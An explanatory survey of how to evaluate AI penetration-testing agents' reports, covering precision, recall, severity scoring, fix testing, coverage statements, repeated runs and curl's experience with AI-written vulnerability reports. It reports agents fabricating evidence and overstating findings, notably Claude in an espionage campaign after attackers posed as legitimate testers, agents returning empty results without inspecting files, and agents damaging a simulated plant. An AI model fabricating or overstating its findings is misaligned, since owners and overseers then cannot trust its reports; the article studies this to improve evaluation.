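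A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a vulnerability can be real even when the report's proof of concept is faulty. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce published vulnerabilities from human researchers' reports, the instructions were often missing steps, although the organisations had confirmed the vulnerabilities and paid for them.

Timing can also matter. Bajaj and colleagues found a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that occurs only when two operations overlap within a very short window. If an attack of this kind worked on 20% of attempts, ten attempts in a row would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so ten failures would not rule the vulnerability out.

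The same unreliability can make a useless repair look successful. If the evaluators repeat the attack on the original version until it works, but try it only once on the repaired version, that attempt has an 80% chance of failing even if the repair did nothing. They would need to try it 14 times to bring the chance of every attempt failing below 5%.

An agent can also miss a real vulnerability because the responses it sees have been altered. In half of their runs, Chen and colleagues put a program between the agent and Juice Shop to alter selected responses. For example, an SQL injection in the login form still worked, but the agent saw a message that the password was invalid. None of the 75 runs with altered SQL injection responses ended in a supported report of the injection, compared with 44% of the normal runs. Real security products may also block or disguise responses, so a failed attack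 through such a product doesn't show that the code behind it is safe.

### What a working attack can miss

Bajaj and colleagues had agents examine about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept they had run against a local copy of the application. Agents then filtered out about half of the reports. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found "many false positives", though they don't give a number.

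Part of the problem was that the agents had installed the applications themselves. An agent that sets up a test shop might turn on a debugging page to get the installation working, and later report that the page leaks passwords. The attack would work every time on that copy but never on the live shop. Repeating the attack from a clean state won't reveal the error if the debugging page is also on in that state. Someone has to compare the test installation with the live one, or independently install the shop using the owner's configuration.

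The agents also misunderstood what users were allowed to do. One reported that user A could reach user B's data through a third-party application with access to both accounts. This was true, but the application's business rules gave both users access to the same data, so there was nothing to fix.

In the invented shop, two buyers from one company might share an order history by design. If an agent opened one buyer's orders from the other's account and reported this as a vulnerability, its proof of concept would work, but the finding would be false.

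Comparing versions wouldn't catch this mistake. If a developer added a check that stopped the two buyers from seeing each other's orders, the attack would work before the change and fail after it, which is the usual sign of a true finding. But the change would have removed a feature. Evaluators need the owner's rules in writing, because only those rules determine whether the buyers should be able to see each other's orders.

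An agent can also revise a proof of concept until it no longer demonstrates the vulnerability. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), an agent writes a test for a known vulnerability, runs it, and judges whether it triggers the flaw as expected, revising it for up to five rounds if it doesn't. The method then compiles and runs every test automatically, because agents can produce tests that look correct but are wrong.

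Running the test catches code that doesn't work. It is less likely to catch a test that works for the wrong reason, such as an attack script that logs in as an administrator because the customer's login kept failing.

A reviewer can guard against this by tracing the attack from beginning to end. The verification step in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) reconstructs the path from attacker-controlled input to the sensitive operation and checks which safeguards and preconditions lie along it. If it can't resolve a condition, it keeps its conclusion cautious. The paper also warns that an LLM judge that only reads the finding may be biased by it, since an invented precondition can sound as plausible as a real one.

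### Invented and overstated evidence

In the examples so far, agents have mostly misread real evidence, but an agent can also make evidence up. The best-known account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, so the work resembled a penetration test, except that the targets had not given permission.

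According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Credentials that don't work make the claim of exploitability false, and a reviewer can check them by trying to log in. The public information may have been accurate, but its importance was overstated. Repeating the attack would only confirm that the information was there, so the reviewer would also have to check whether it was ever secret.

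Anthropic is describing a weakness in its own product, which makes the account more credible. But the company doesn't say how many results it examined or how many were false, so "frequently" could mean almost any rate. The campaign also took place in September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. The account is evidence that fabrication happened in real operations, but it can't be used to estimate how common fabrication is in reports from today's agents.

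There still seems to be no measured rate of fabrication for penetration test reports in 2026. The closest work is ATOBench, in which Chen and colleagues ran five models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on three kinds of vulnerability in Juice Shop. A run counted as a success only if the agent had obtained the key evidence, its final report stated the vulnerability, and the log supported that statement.

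| Vulnerability | Successful normal runs (of 75) |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 44.0% |
| Reading another customer's basket | 45.3% |
| Password data inside a login token | 84.0% |

The other 56% of SQL injection runs were unsuccessful, but not all of them involved fabrication. A run also counts as unsuccessful if the agent failed to find the injection within its limit of 40 tool calls, even if its report was honest. To get a fabrication rate, evaluators would have to divide the number of unsupported claims by the total number of claims the agents made.

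The method is still worth copying because it compares the report with the log. Two LLM judges checked every report without knowing which model had written it, and agreed on 416 of 450 results. An adjudicator settled the other 34, and a human security expert then audited all 450.

If Report A on the invented shop quotes a server response with other customers' orders, the log should contain the request and that response. If the log shows an error page instead, the quotation is false. This check needs no answer key or access to the shop, but it works only if software outside the agent's control records the log. Otherwise, the agent could invent log entries as well as server responses.

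A long log by itself is weak evidence that a finding is true. When Chen and colleagues hid the evidence of SQL injection, the typical run took 14 more actions than its normal counterpart, nine of them repeats, and ended without proof. Evaluators have to find the specific response that supports the claim.

Models may also invent facts less often than they reason badly, at least when they are given the evidence. Lu and colleagues sorted the wrong explanations in their study into twelve types of error. For all ten models, the most frequent types were misreading the code and faulty logic, such as ignoring an existing check that would have refuted the conclusion. The models made up variables or function calls less often. A penetration testing agent has to collect its own evidence over many steps, so it may have more opportunities to fill gaps with details it never saw.

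### Accuracy of severity ratings

Severity is harder to mark as true or false because experts can agree on every fact and still disagree on the rating. The CVSS formula makes some of the reasons visible. In version 3.1 of the scale, for an attack whose effects stay within one component, the basic score is:

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

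exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning how far the attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The factor for privileges is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if they need an ordinary one. The remaining factors are 0.85 if the attack works over the internet, 0.77 if it is easy and 0.85 if it needs no help from a victim.

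The SQL injection in the order search can get four different scores:

| Effect of the attack | Does a customer account count as a privilege? | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads orders | Yes | 6.5 | Medium |
| Reads orders | No, anyone can register | 7.5 | High |
| Reads, changes and deletes data | Yes | 8.8 | High |
| Reads, changes and deletes data | No, anyone can register | 9.8 | Critical |

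The agent rated the injection critical, but its proof of concept only showed that a search returned other customers' orders, which supports a severity score of 6.5 or 7.5. The injection may well also allow an attacker to delete the whole database, but the agent hasn't demonstrated this, and testing it on a live shop would be reckless. The report should therefore present the critical rating as a reasonable suspicion.

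Bug bounty payments are another measure of severity. Organisations paid researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each vulnerability in BountyBench. A payment shows what a vulnerability was worth to the software's owner, who had confirmed it, which a general formula can't show. But it depends on the owner's budget, so a $500 payment from a small project might reflect a more serious problem than a $5,000 payment from a large company.

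Before grading an agent's ratings, evaluators should measure how often experts agree. Two experts can rate every true finding without seeing the agent's ratings. Suppose they agree on 6 of Report A's 8 true findings, and A's ratings match each expert's on 5. A then agrees with each expert 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% between the experts. That is a difference of one finding out of eight, which is too small to show that A's ratings are worse than an expert's.

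It also matters whether a report rates severity too high or too low. A developer may waste a day on a trivial flaw rated as critical, but a critical flaw rated as trivial may stay open for months. One professional in the university test underrated the directory of 27,000 users in this way. An average error can hide such mistakes, because overrated and underrated findings cancel out. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues scored severity, so a model that does well in their tests could still be bad at setting priorities.

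### Accuracy of recommended fixes

Evaluators can test a fix the same way they test an attack, once somebody has applied it. In BountyBench's repair tasks, an agent receives the details of one vulnerability and changes the code to remove it. The evaluation software then restarts the system with the new code, and the repair succeeds if a known attack fails and tests of normal functions pass. For Lunary, a successful agent added a condition to the database command so that it deleted a project only if the project belonged to the user's organisation.

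The tests of normal functions prevent an easy form of cheating. Switching off the order search would stop the SQL injection, so it would pass as a repair if the test only repeated the attack.

OpenAI's Codex, running o3, repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities within three attempts but found a new vulnerability in only 12.5% of the search tasks. These results are from 2025, and both rates have probably improved since. The gap matters because the agent started each repair with a correct description of the problem. In a penetration test, the agent works from its own description, so a mistake about the cause can lead to a wrong fix.

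A recommendation in a report is usually a sentence that a developer has to turn into a code change. "Filter the search text" could lead to a sound repair, or to a list of forbidden characters that might block the proof of concept and little else. In ATOBench, the program that hid successful attacks recognised certain SQL injections by their raw text. When the researchers wrote the same attack with escape codes in place of the characters, the program didn't recognise it, and Juice Shop decoded it and let them log in. A developer's list of forbidden characters could fail in the same way.

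Zhang and colleagues used one attack per vulnerability for simplicity, but acknowledge that a repair that withstands several attacks deserves more confidence. Extra attacks take work to write, but two or three variants per vulnerability seems manageable for a shop with ten known vulnerabilities.

Testing the fix can also reveal that a report gives the wrong cause. If the developer in the `strncpy` example had replaced `sprintf` and then repeated an attack that triggered the real defect, the attack would still have worked. Retesting catches some errors that a judge misses when it compares only a vulnerability's existence and location.

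*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) combines the steps by having an agent find each of 920 real vulnerabilities, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. The paper describes preparing tests of normal functions on this scale as a significant challenge, because the tests need to cover enough of what the software does. If the tests for the invented shop never include an order from a customer with an apostrophe in their name, a repair that blocks apostrophes will pass, even though it prevents customers like Mrs O'Brien from finding their orders.

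## Completeness: how many vulnerabilities a report finds, and which

A report can be accurate in every line and still omit most of what is wrong with the target. Report B on the invented web shop has at most one false finding, but it leaves out six of the ten vulnerabilities in the original answer key. How bad that is depends on which kind of completeness the owner needs:

- the share of the known vulnerabilities that the report includes, which is recall;
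- the share of the important vulnerabilities that it includes;
- the share of the target that the tester examined, which testers call coverage.

Report B has low recall but includes both critical vulnerabilities. Its five findings don't show whether the agent examined every page of the shop or only three.

### Short reports from thorough and shallow tests

Suppose two agents test another shop, a well-built one with 40 pages, and report the same two vulnerabilities. One agent logged in as a customer and as a shop assistant, opened all 40 pages and attacked every form. The other found the two flaws, both in the login page, and stopped. If the shop has no other flaws, the reports have the same precision and recall, and could be identical word for word. But only the thorough test gives the owner some reason to trust the other 39 pages.

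Real agents sometimes stop early. In the Airbnb study, Opus 4.7 returned empty lists without opening any files, and a careful agent that found nothing would have returned the same lists.

High coverage doesn't guarantee high recall either, because a tester can look at a flaw and miss it. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known vulnerability. One plugin, Responsive Lightbox, makes a visitor's text harmless and then rearranges it in a way that lets an attacker's script back in. Some models read this code and concluded that the first step made it safe. None of the 90 reports on the plugin includes the flaw.

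*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives a similar result for 84 bug hunts on 12 targets. The number of functions an agent inspected had almost no relation to the number of different bugs it found (a rank correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so a count of inspected functions is clearly a poor substitute for a list of bugs. The hunts involved different models and targets, so the result doesn't mean that agents can find bugs in code they never read.

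### What a coverage statement must contain

A checkable statement of test coverage identifies what the agent tested, the account it used, the type of weakness it looked for, the result, and the relevant log entries. Nobody can check the sentence "we tested the whole application" because it lacks these details. One line for the invented shop might read: "Order search, as an ordinary customer: SQL injection, 14 variants tried, vulnerable (finding 1), requests 2210 to 2223."

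The statement also needs a list of everything in scope, preferably from the owner. Otherwise an agent that never discovered the administration area could truthfully claim to have tested every page it knew about. The statement should also list anything the agent skipped and why, such as a missing password or a risk of damage.

An evaluator can then pick 20 lines at random and look for the matching requests in a log that the agent couldn't edit. If all 20 are there, up to about 17% of all the lines could still be unsupported, but the agent is very unlikely to have made up most of the lines.

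Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, used a similar rule to score partial progress on practice machines. They wrote a checklist of subtasks from at least two published solutions and gave credit for a subtask only if the transcript contained command output or other direct evidence, not just the agent's claim to have finished it.

In tests, giving agents a running record of what they had already explored did not improve the results. In the failed runs that could be reviewed, the agent usually had the evidence it needed for the next step but never acted on it. A coverage record is useful to the reader of a report, but there's little sign yet that it helps the agent.

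Coverage could also be measured by security properties, such as that no customer of the shop can read another customer's orders. *MobileCybench* (2026) uses 495 automatic probes to detect whether attacks on 13 Android applications have broken such properties. The probes don't depend on a list of known flaws, so they can also detect new ones. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The shop's owner would probably learn more from a list of the properties that an agent tried to break than from a count of pages.

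### What makes a vulnerability important

A vulnerability's importance depends on whether attackers can reach it as well as on its severity. For example, attackers can exploit the flaw in Responsive Lightbox only if the site's administrator has turned on an option that is off by default. The CVSS base score doesn't account for such settings.

Minor flaws can also matter because an attacker can combine them. Suppose the invented shop's login page reveals which email addresses have accounts (low severity) and allows unlimited password guesses (medium severity). An attacker could use the first flaw to list the customers and the second to break into accounts with weak passwords. Report A includes both flaws, because it matches every low and medium entry in the key, and B includes neither. Bajaj and colleagues noticed that agents can combine vulnerabilities this way themselves when they have a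 list of them.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, measured how well severity scores capture a weakness's role in an attack. Experts built 12 vulnerable web systems, drawing on real incidents. In one, the attacker must log in with a weak administrator password before uploading a file that runs commands on the server. At each step, the experts rated how useful every available weakness would be for the next move.

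The researchers then compared other rankings with the experts' ratings, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Ranking by CVSS scored 0.245, and rankings by nine language models from 2023 to 2025 averaged 0.25. The scale is strict, since a ranking with entirely different top choices scores zero even if the rest of the order is right. Still, CVSS is clearly a poor guide to what an attacker would do next, so an owner can't rely on it alone to decide what to fix first.

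A more direct test is to repair one vulnerability on a copy of the shop and see whether an attacker can still get the customer data. If every known route fails, that vulnerability was key. This takes a lot of work, so most evaluators use severity instead.

### Weighting by severity

Conde and colleagues give an agent 50 points for each critical vulnerability it finds, 30 for each high one, 15 for medium and 3 for low. The original key for the invented shop is worth 241 points:

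2 × 50 + 3 × 30 + 3 × 15 + 2 × 3 = 241

Report A earns 30 + 45 + 6 = 81 points, or 33.6%. Report B earns 100 + 60 = 160 points, or 66.4%. B therefore goes from well behind to well ahead. The milder severity points that Lin and colleagues used on the university network give the same order:

| Points for critical, high, medium, low | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (ordinary recall) | 60.0% | 40.0% |
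| 8, 5, 3, 2 (Lin and colleagues) | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| 50, 30, 15, 3 (Conde and colleagues) | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The exact weights are arbitrary, as Conde and colleagues acknowledge, and the jumps between severity labels can change a score a lot. The SQL injection in the order search could reasonably score 6.5 or 7.5 on CVSS, so it could earn either 15 points or 30. The weights also ignore combinations. A's two login flaws earn 18 points in total, even though together they let an attacker take over accounts. Evaluators should at least report the number of findings at each severity level next to the weighted score.

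Weighting changed the order of two real agents in the pilot by Ho, where four models tested a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. It barely changed the models' combined recall, which went from 33.3% to 32.3%:

| Model | Website, found | Website, weighted | Plant, found | Plant, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 75.0% | 8 of 10 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 67.9% | 2 of 10 | 14.8% |
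| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 0.0% | 1 of 10 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 3.6% | 1 of 10 | 7.4% |

On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found one more vulnerability than Claude Haiku, but Haiku's were more serious. With one run each, either difference could be luck. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini had 73% recall on the website but only 20% on the plant, so recall on one target is a weak predictor of recall on another. Ho used small models to limit costs, and much stronger ones were available by October 2026.

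The agents that found more also did more damage. During Claude Haiku's test, the simulated plant passed only 17% of its regular health checks, and the agent made one unsafe change to the plant's state. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's requests exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. An agent that obeyed stricter rules might well have found less, so recall figures are comparable only if the agents worked under the same rules of engagement and evaluators checked that the agents followed them.

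### How the choice of F-score picks the winner

F1 gives precision and recall equal importance. The general formula lets the evaluator choose, through a number called β:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 0.5 it is F0.5, which gives precision four times the weight of recall. An owner who can't afford to chase false alarms might prefer F0.5. On the original key, the two measures disagree about the shop:

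| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 54.5% | 60% | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Report B | 80% | 40% | 0.533 | 0.667 |

Report A scores higher on F1, while report B scores higher on F0.5. They tie when β is about 0.84. An evaluator who picks β after seeing the results can therefore choose which report ranks higher, which is a good reason to fix β in advance.

B's lead on F0.5 also depends on counting A's unmatched findings as false. After the experts confirmed two of them and extended the key to 12 entries, A's F0.5 rose to 0.714 and B's fell to 0.625, so A scored higher on both measures. B still has 59% of the new severity total, against A's 41%.

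Neither F-score accounts for severity. An evaluator could set a minimum precision and compare the severity-weighted recall of the agents that reach it. Conde and colleagues suggest a similar rule with ordinary recall and mention 95% as a possible minimum, which neither of the shop's reports would reach.

### How much agents find in one run

In May 2026, Conde and colleagues published a comparison of nine combinations of tool and model. They ran the penetration testing tools Strix and PentAGI with each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus), and the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek v3.1 dates from 2025 and the other models from early 2026.

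Each configuration attacked the three targets, with their 108 known vulnerabilities, three times from a clean installation. The agents got the web address but no source code, and were told to find and exploit everything.

No configuration found all the known vulnerabilities in a single run. Claude Code had the highest recall and the highest F1, with a precision of 81.24%, and it was also the cheapest and fastest. The other figures below follow from that precision and the published differences between the top four configurations, so they are approximate:

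| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 43% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Even the best configuration missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities in a typical run. With the same model, PentAGI and Strix produced results that resemble the shop's two reports. PentAGI led by 12 points on F1, but the more cautious Strix matched it on F0.5. PentAGI also had the highest severity score, while Claude Code found the widest range of weakness types.

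Claude Code's precision is 81%, so roughly one in five of its findings is false. A company that scans hundreds of applications may find this intolerable. Of these four configurations, only Strix would meet a 95% minimum for precision, but its report leaves out about three quarters of the known vulnerabilities.

Conde and colleagues also recorded when Claude Code made each finding. True findings accumulated fairly steadily throughout the runs, so stopping a test early would probably have lowered recall. In one run on paygoat, however, false findings increased rapidly in the second half while true findings levelled off. A time limit that suits one application can therefore be too short or too long for another.

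### Where agents lose vulnerabilities

An agent can miss a weakness because it doesn't think of it, wrongly dismisses it, or chooses a different attack. *PentestEval* tests for these failures separately. In its first graded step, a model gets a profile of the target, with details such as software versions and open ports, and searches for weaknesses that might apply. On average, the nine models found 45% of the weaknesses on the experts' list, and 39% of what they collected was on it. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, found the largest share of the list, at 71%.

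These figures describe candidates listed before any attack, so they aren't comparable with the recall of a finished report, but they do show which weaknesses the models tended to overlook. The models did especially poorly on weaknesses without a CVE number, identifying only 17% on average. One system ran the reporting program JimuReport on the common framework Spring Boot, and most models looked up flaws in Spring Boot but overlooked the published ones in JimuReport.

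Yang, Cheng and colleagues also chained the steps together with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and counted how often the attack reached its final goal:

| Pipeline | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o does every step | 31% |
| Experts supply the list of possible weaknesses | 50% |
| Experts supply the filtered list of weaknesses that apply | 53% |
| Experts choose the attacks | 67% |

A more complete list helped a lot, but half of the attacks failed even with the experts' list. Asking an agent to search more widely would therefore solve only part of the problem.

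Newer models do better on attacks of this type. In tests by Lovelace and colleagues, an autonomous system with Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three practice machines. An older system with Kimi K2.5 broke into one and completed about half of the subtasks on the other two. The systems differed in much more than the model, and all three machines have public solutions that may be in the training data. Breaking in, like capturing a flag, also takes only one working route, so these results don't show how many of a machine's vulnerabilities a system would find.

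### What two researchers found in 360 reports

Neef and colleagues asked six models, all from early 2026, to write a security report on each of the four WordPress plugins. They used five prompts and ran each combination three times, which produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed the reports by hand. They searched each one for keywords related to the known vulnerability and accepted a finding if its type, location and parameter matched the published attack. The two disagreed in fewer than five cases.

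| Model | Reports that include the known vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% |

The human review makes these figures more trustworthy than most, but they cover only four vulnerabilities. No model found the one in Responsive Lightbox, so the highest rate any model reached on the other three matters more than how far the models fell short of 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 found those three in 38 of 45 reports, or 84%.

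The study has no precision figure because the researchers didn't have time to check the other findings, including most of the 48 in one of Claude's reports.

Telling the model which type of vulnerability to look for generally improved detection and reduced the number of findings. A client can't give this hint for an unknown flaw, but could run one test for each common type. Longer and more elaborate instructions made little difference.

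Individual reports also varied more than the averages show. Qwen 3.5 had a detection rate of exactly 35% in all three rounds, but for half of the combinations of plugin and prompt, it found the vulnerability in some rounds and missed it in others. An owner who bought one report could not have known whether it came from a round that found the vulnerability or one that missed it.

### Adding up repeated runs

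If different runs find different vulnerabilities, the owner can run the agent several times and combine the reports. Conde and colleagues scored their three runs this way, counting each vulnerability once. Combining the runs raised the recall of Strix with Sonnet 4.6 from roughly 26% to about 50%, and its combined F0.5 was the highest of all nine configurations.

The gain was still smaller than it would be if every vulnerability had an independent 26% chance of being found in each run. Three runs would then find about 60% of them (1 − 0.74³). The likely reason is that Strix found some vulnerabilities in nearly every run and others in almost none.

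For PentAGI with the same model, combining the runs made F0.5 worse, because false findings piled up faster than true ones. The shop shows how this happens. Suppose both agents test it twice more, and the combined reports each match seven of the original ten entries. B's agent adds one new false finding per run and A's agent adds five, with unmatched findings again counted as false:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
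|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, one run | 60% | 54.5% | 0.571 |
| A's agent, three runs | 70% | 7/22 = 31.8% | 0.438 |
| Report B, one run | 40% | 80% | 0.533 |
| B's agent, three runs | 70% | 7/10 = 70% | 0.700 |

False findings probably vary more from run to run than true ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code scanners, models examined the same code five times. Of 158 findings that matched the company's own scanner, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of 161 unmatched findings, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and half appeared just once. Some unmatched findings may be real flaws that the scanner missed, so the actual difference between true and false findings could be smaller.

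Keeping only the findings that recur across runs can raise precision but lower recall. *PROBE* measured this trade-off for ordinary software bugs by comparing agents' findings with bugs that maintainers had fixed. Keeping every finding from any run gave the highest recall, 26.7% with the model Muse Spark 1.3. Keeping only those that appeared in every run gave the highest precision, 10.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Precision was low partly because the list of fixed bugs omits real bugs that nobody has fixed. For a penetration test, it seems better to retest findings that appear only once than to discard them, since a rare finding might be important.

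Each extra scan adds fewer new findings than the one before. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with GPT-5 mini produced 243 different findings, but only 56 of them appeared in every scan. On average, three scans together contained 76% of the 243, and five contained 86%. These percentages are shares of everything the ten scans reported, true or false, so they can approach 100% while the scanner's recall stays low.

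Running several different models can find more vulnerabilities than running one model repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could rediscover 95 published vulnerabilities. Four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna, the best single model, found 65. One pass with each of the four leading models would find 68 on average, and twelve passes with three cheap models found 70 at about half of Luna's cost. In one version of the test, all forty passes together still missed 11 vulnerabilities. Adding passes or models doesn't help when every model makes the same mistake, as all six did with Responsive Lightbox.

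### What three runs can prove

Conde and colleagues compared their top four configurations in pairs, with a p-value and an effect size for each difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two configurations were equally good. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical variation between runs. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large.

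When both agents used Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI's F1 score was 12.35 points higher than Strix's (p = 0.058, d = 2.17). The p-value is just above the usual limit of 0.05, but Conde and colleagues argue against dismissing the difference because the effect is large and three runs give the test little power. They are right that a high p-value doesn't show that two agents are equal.

But when both agents have three runs, d almost entirely determines the p-value, so it isn't independent confirmation. In that case, p falls below 0.05 only when d exceeds about 2.3. An estimate of d from so few runs is also very imprecise. For PentAGI's lead, a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to more than 4.

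An effect size labeled "large" can also mislead. Claude Code's 4.4-point lead over PentAGI with Sonnet has an effect size (d) of 0.85, which counts as large, but its p-value is 0.36, so the lead is not a sound basis for choosing a product. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.8 would take about 26 runs of each agent, and most evaluators can manage closer to three.

With 24 comparisons (six pairs on four measures), one or two p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Eight did, so some of the differences are almost certainly real. The best supported are Claude Code's leads in recall over Strix with Sonnet and over PentAGI with GPT-5.4, both with p-values below 0.005. Even those would fail the strictest correction for 24 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.002.

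More runs on the same targets would not show how the agents perform on other targets. The p-values apply only to the three applications tested, and Conde and colleagues found that the order of the configurations can change substantially from one target to another. The same limit applies to the WordPress study, whose 60 reports per model cover only four vulnerabilities. An evaluator with money for 30 more runs should probably spend it on new targets first.

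### Results with newer models

The agents in the Ethiack comparison were about six months old by October 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the newest models. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how later models perform on a hard kind of flaw. The researchers collected 132 real business logic vulnerabilities, where an application allows something that its own rules forbid. They gave an agent 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, and tested it once with only the running application and once with the source code as well.

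Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23.1% of its attempts (19.7% without the source code and 26.5% with it). Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 vulnerabilities. These results come from single attempts under tight limits, but in a follow-up on hard cases, few of the failures became successes with more time and money. GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the follow-up, succeeding in 4 of 20 attempts.

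The researchers had removed product names and other clues from the software. When they restored the clues for 20 of the vulnerabilities, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. An agent may therefore find many of the vulnerabilities in a famous application by remembering them. This could also affect the Ethiack comparison, because its three targets are all public.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the follow-up, has no score because safety filters blocked all 20 of its attempts. Yang, Xu and colleagues list blocked attempts separately, and Lovelace and colleagues excluded refusals from their results. Both choices make sense for measuring what a model can do, but for an owner who has paid for a test, a blocked agent has a recall of zero. An evaluation meant to guide buyers should therefore count blocked attempts and refusals too.

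## Whether evaluators reward polished writing over correct findings

Report A on the invented web shop is long and polished, while Report B is short and blunt. An evaluator who reads both without testing the shop might prefer A for its prose. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Reading a finding costs much less than checking it, so evaluators are tempted to stop at reading.
2. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right.
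3. Evaluators treat fluency, length and formatting as signs of quality.

If all three hold, evaluators who only read the report will favour polished writing. Grading against an answer key reduces this risk, because the judge only decides whether a finding describes a known vulnerability. The risk is greater for causes, severity ratings and findings that don't match the key, and for reports to paying clients, which have no key.

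### The cost of checking

Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with many billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) how a security team of seven experienced maintainers assesses each vulnerability report. Reading a report might take ten minutes, but assessing it takes from hours to several days and usually occupies several team members.

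A working proof of concept lets evaluators rely less on how well a report is written. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-written reports often include good proofs of concept, which used to be complicated for reporters to produce. A maintainer who can run a script and watch curl crash knows within minutes that the bug exists, but still has to work out whether an attacker could use it and how much harm it would do.

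In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg still estimates that assessing each issue takes hours to days, and says that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that names a nonexistent function, but if the bug is real, somebody has to work out who could exploit it. So reading a report still takes much less time than checking it, especially for claims about exploitability and severity.

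### What happened to curl's reports

The slides also describe an invented report. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output was made up. Reports like this sounded confident and were overly polite.

Curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports until the end of January 2026. Stenberg says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that the share of submissions that were real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026, which brought the year's total to 20. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation for ending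 the rewards, which was that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

The reports later improved. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, from around April 2026, puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%, with ordinary bugs making up another 30%. By October, Stenberg considered invented reports "practically gone", although every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

In November, he published the results of a scan by Anthropic in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Curl had asked for this scan.

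| Period | What curl received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Years before 2025 | Submissions for reward | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Submissions for reward | Under 5% |
| Sixteen hours in January 2026 | 7 submissions for reward | 0 |
| Around April 2026 | Submissions without reward | 15–16% |
| November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities from one scan | 5 (11%) |

The improvement began soon after the rewards ended, so it is hard to tell whether ending them caused it. Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of other projects, including glibc, Vim and Node.js, had noticed the same change, which supports his explanation. Ending the rewards may still have helped at curl.

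Rewards also affect who sends reports. Someone who submits ten guesses loses little if nine are false, whereas a firm that sells a penetration test has to answer to its client for false findings. The under-5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the precision of commissioned tests.

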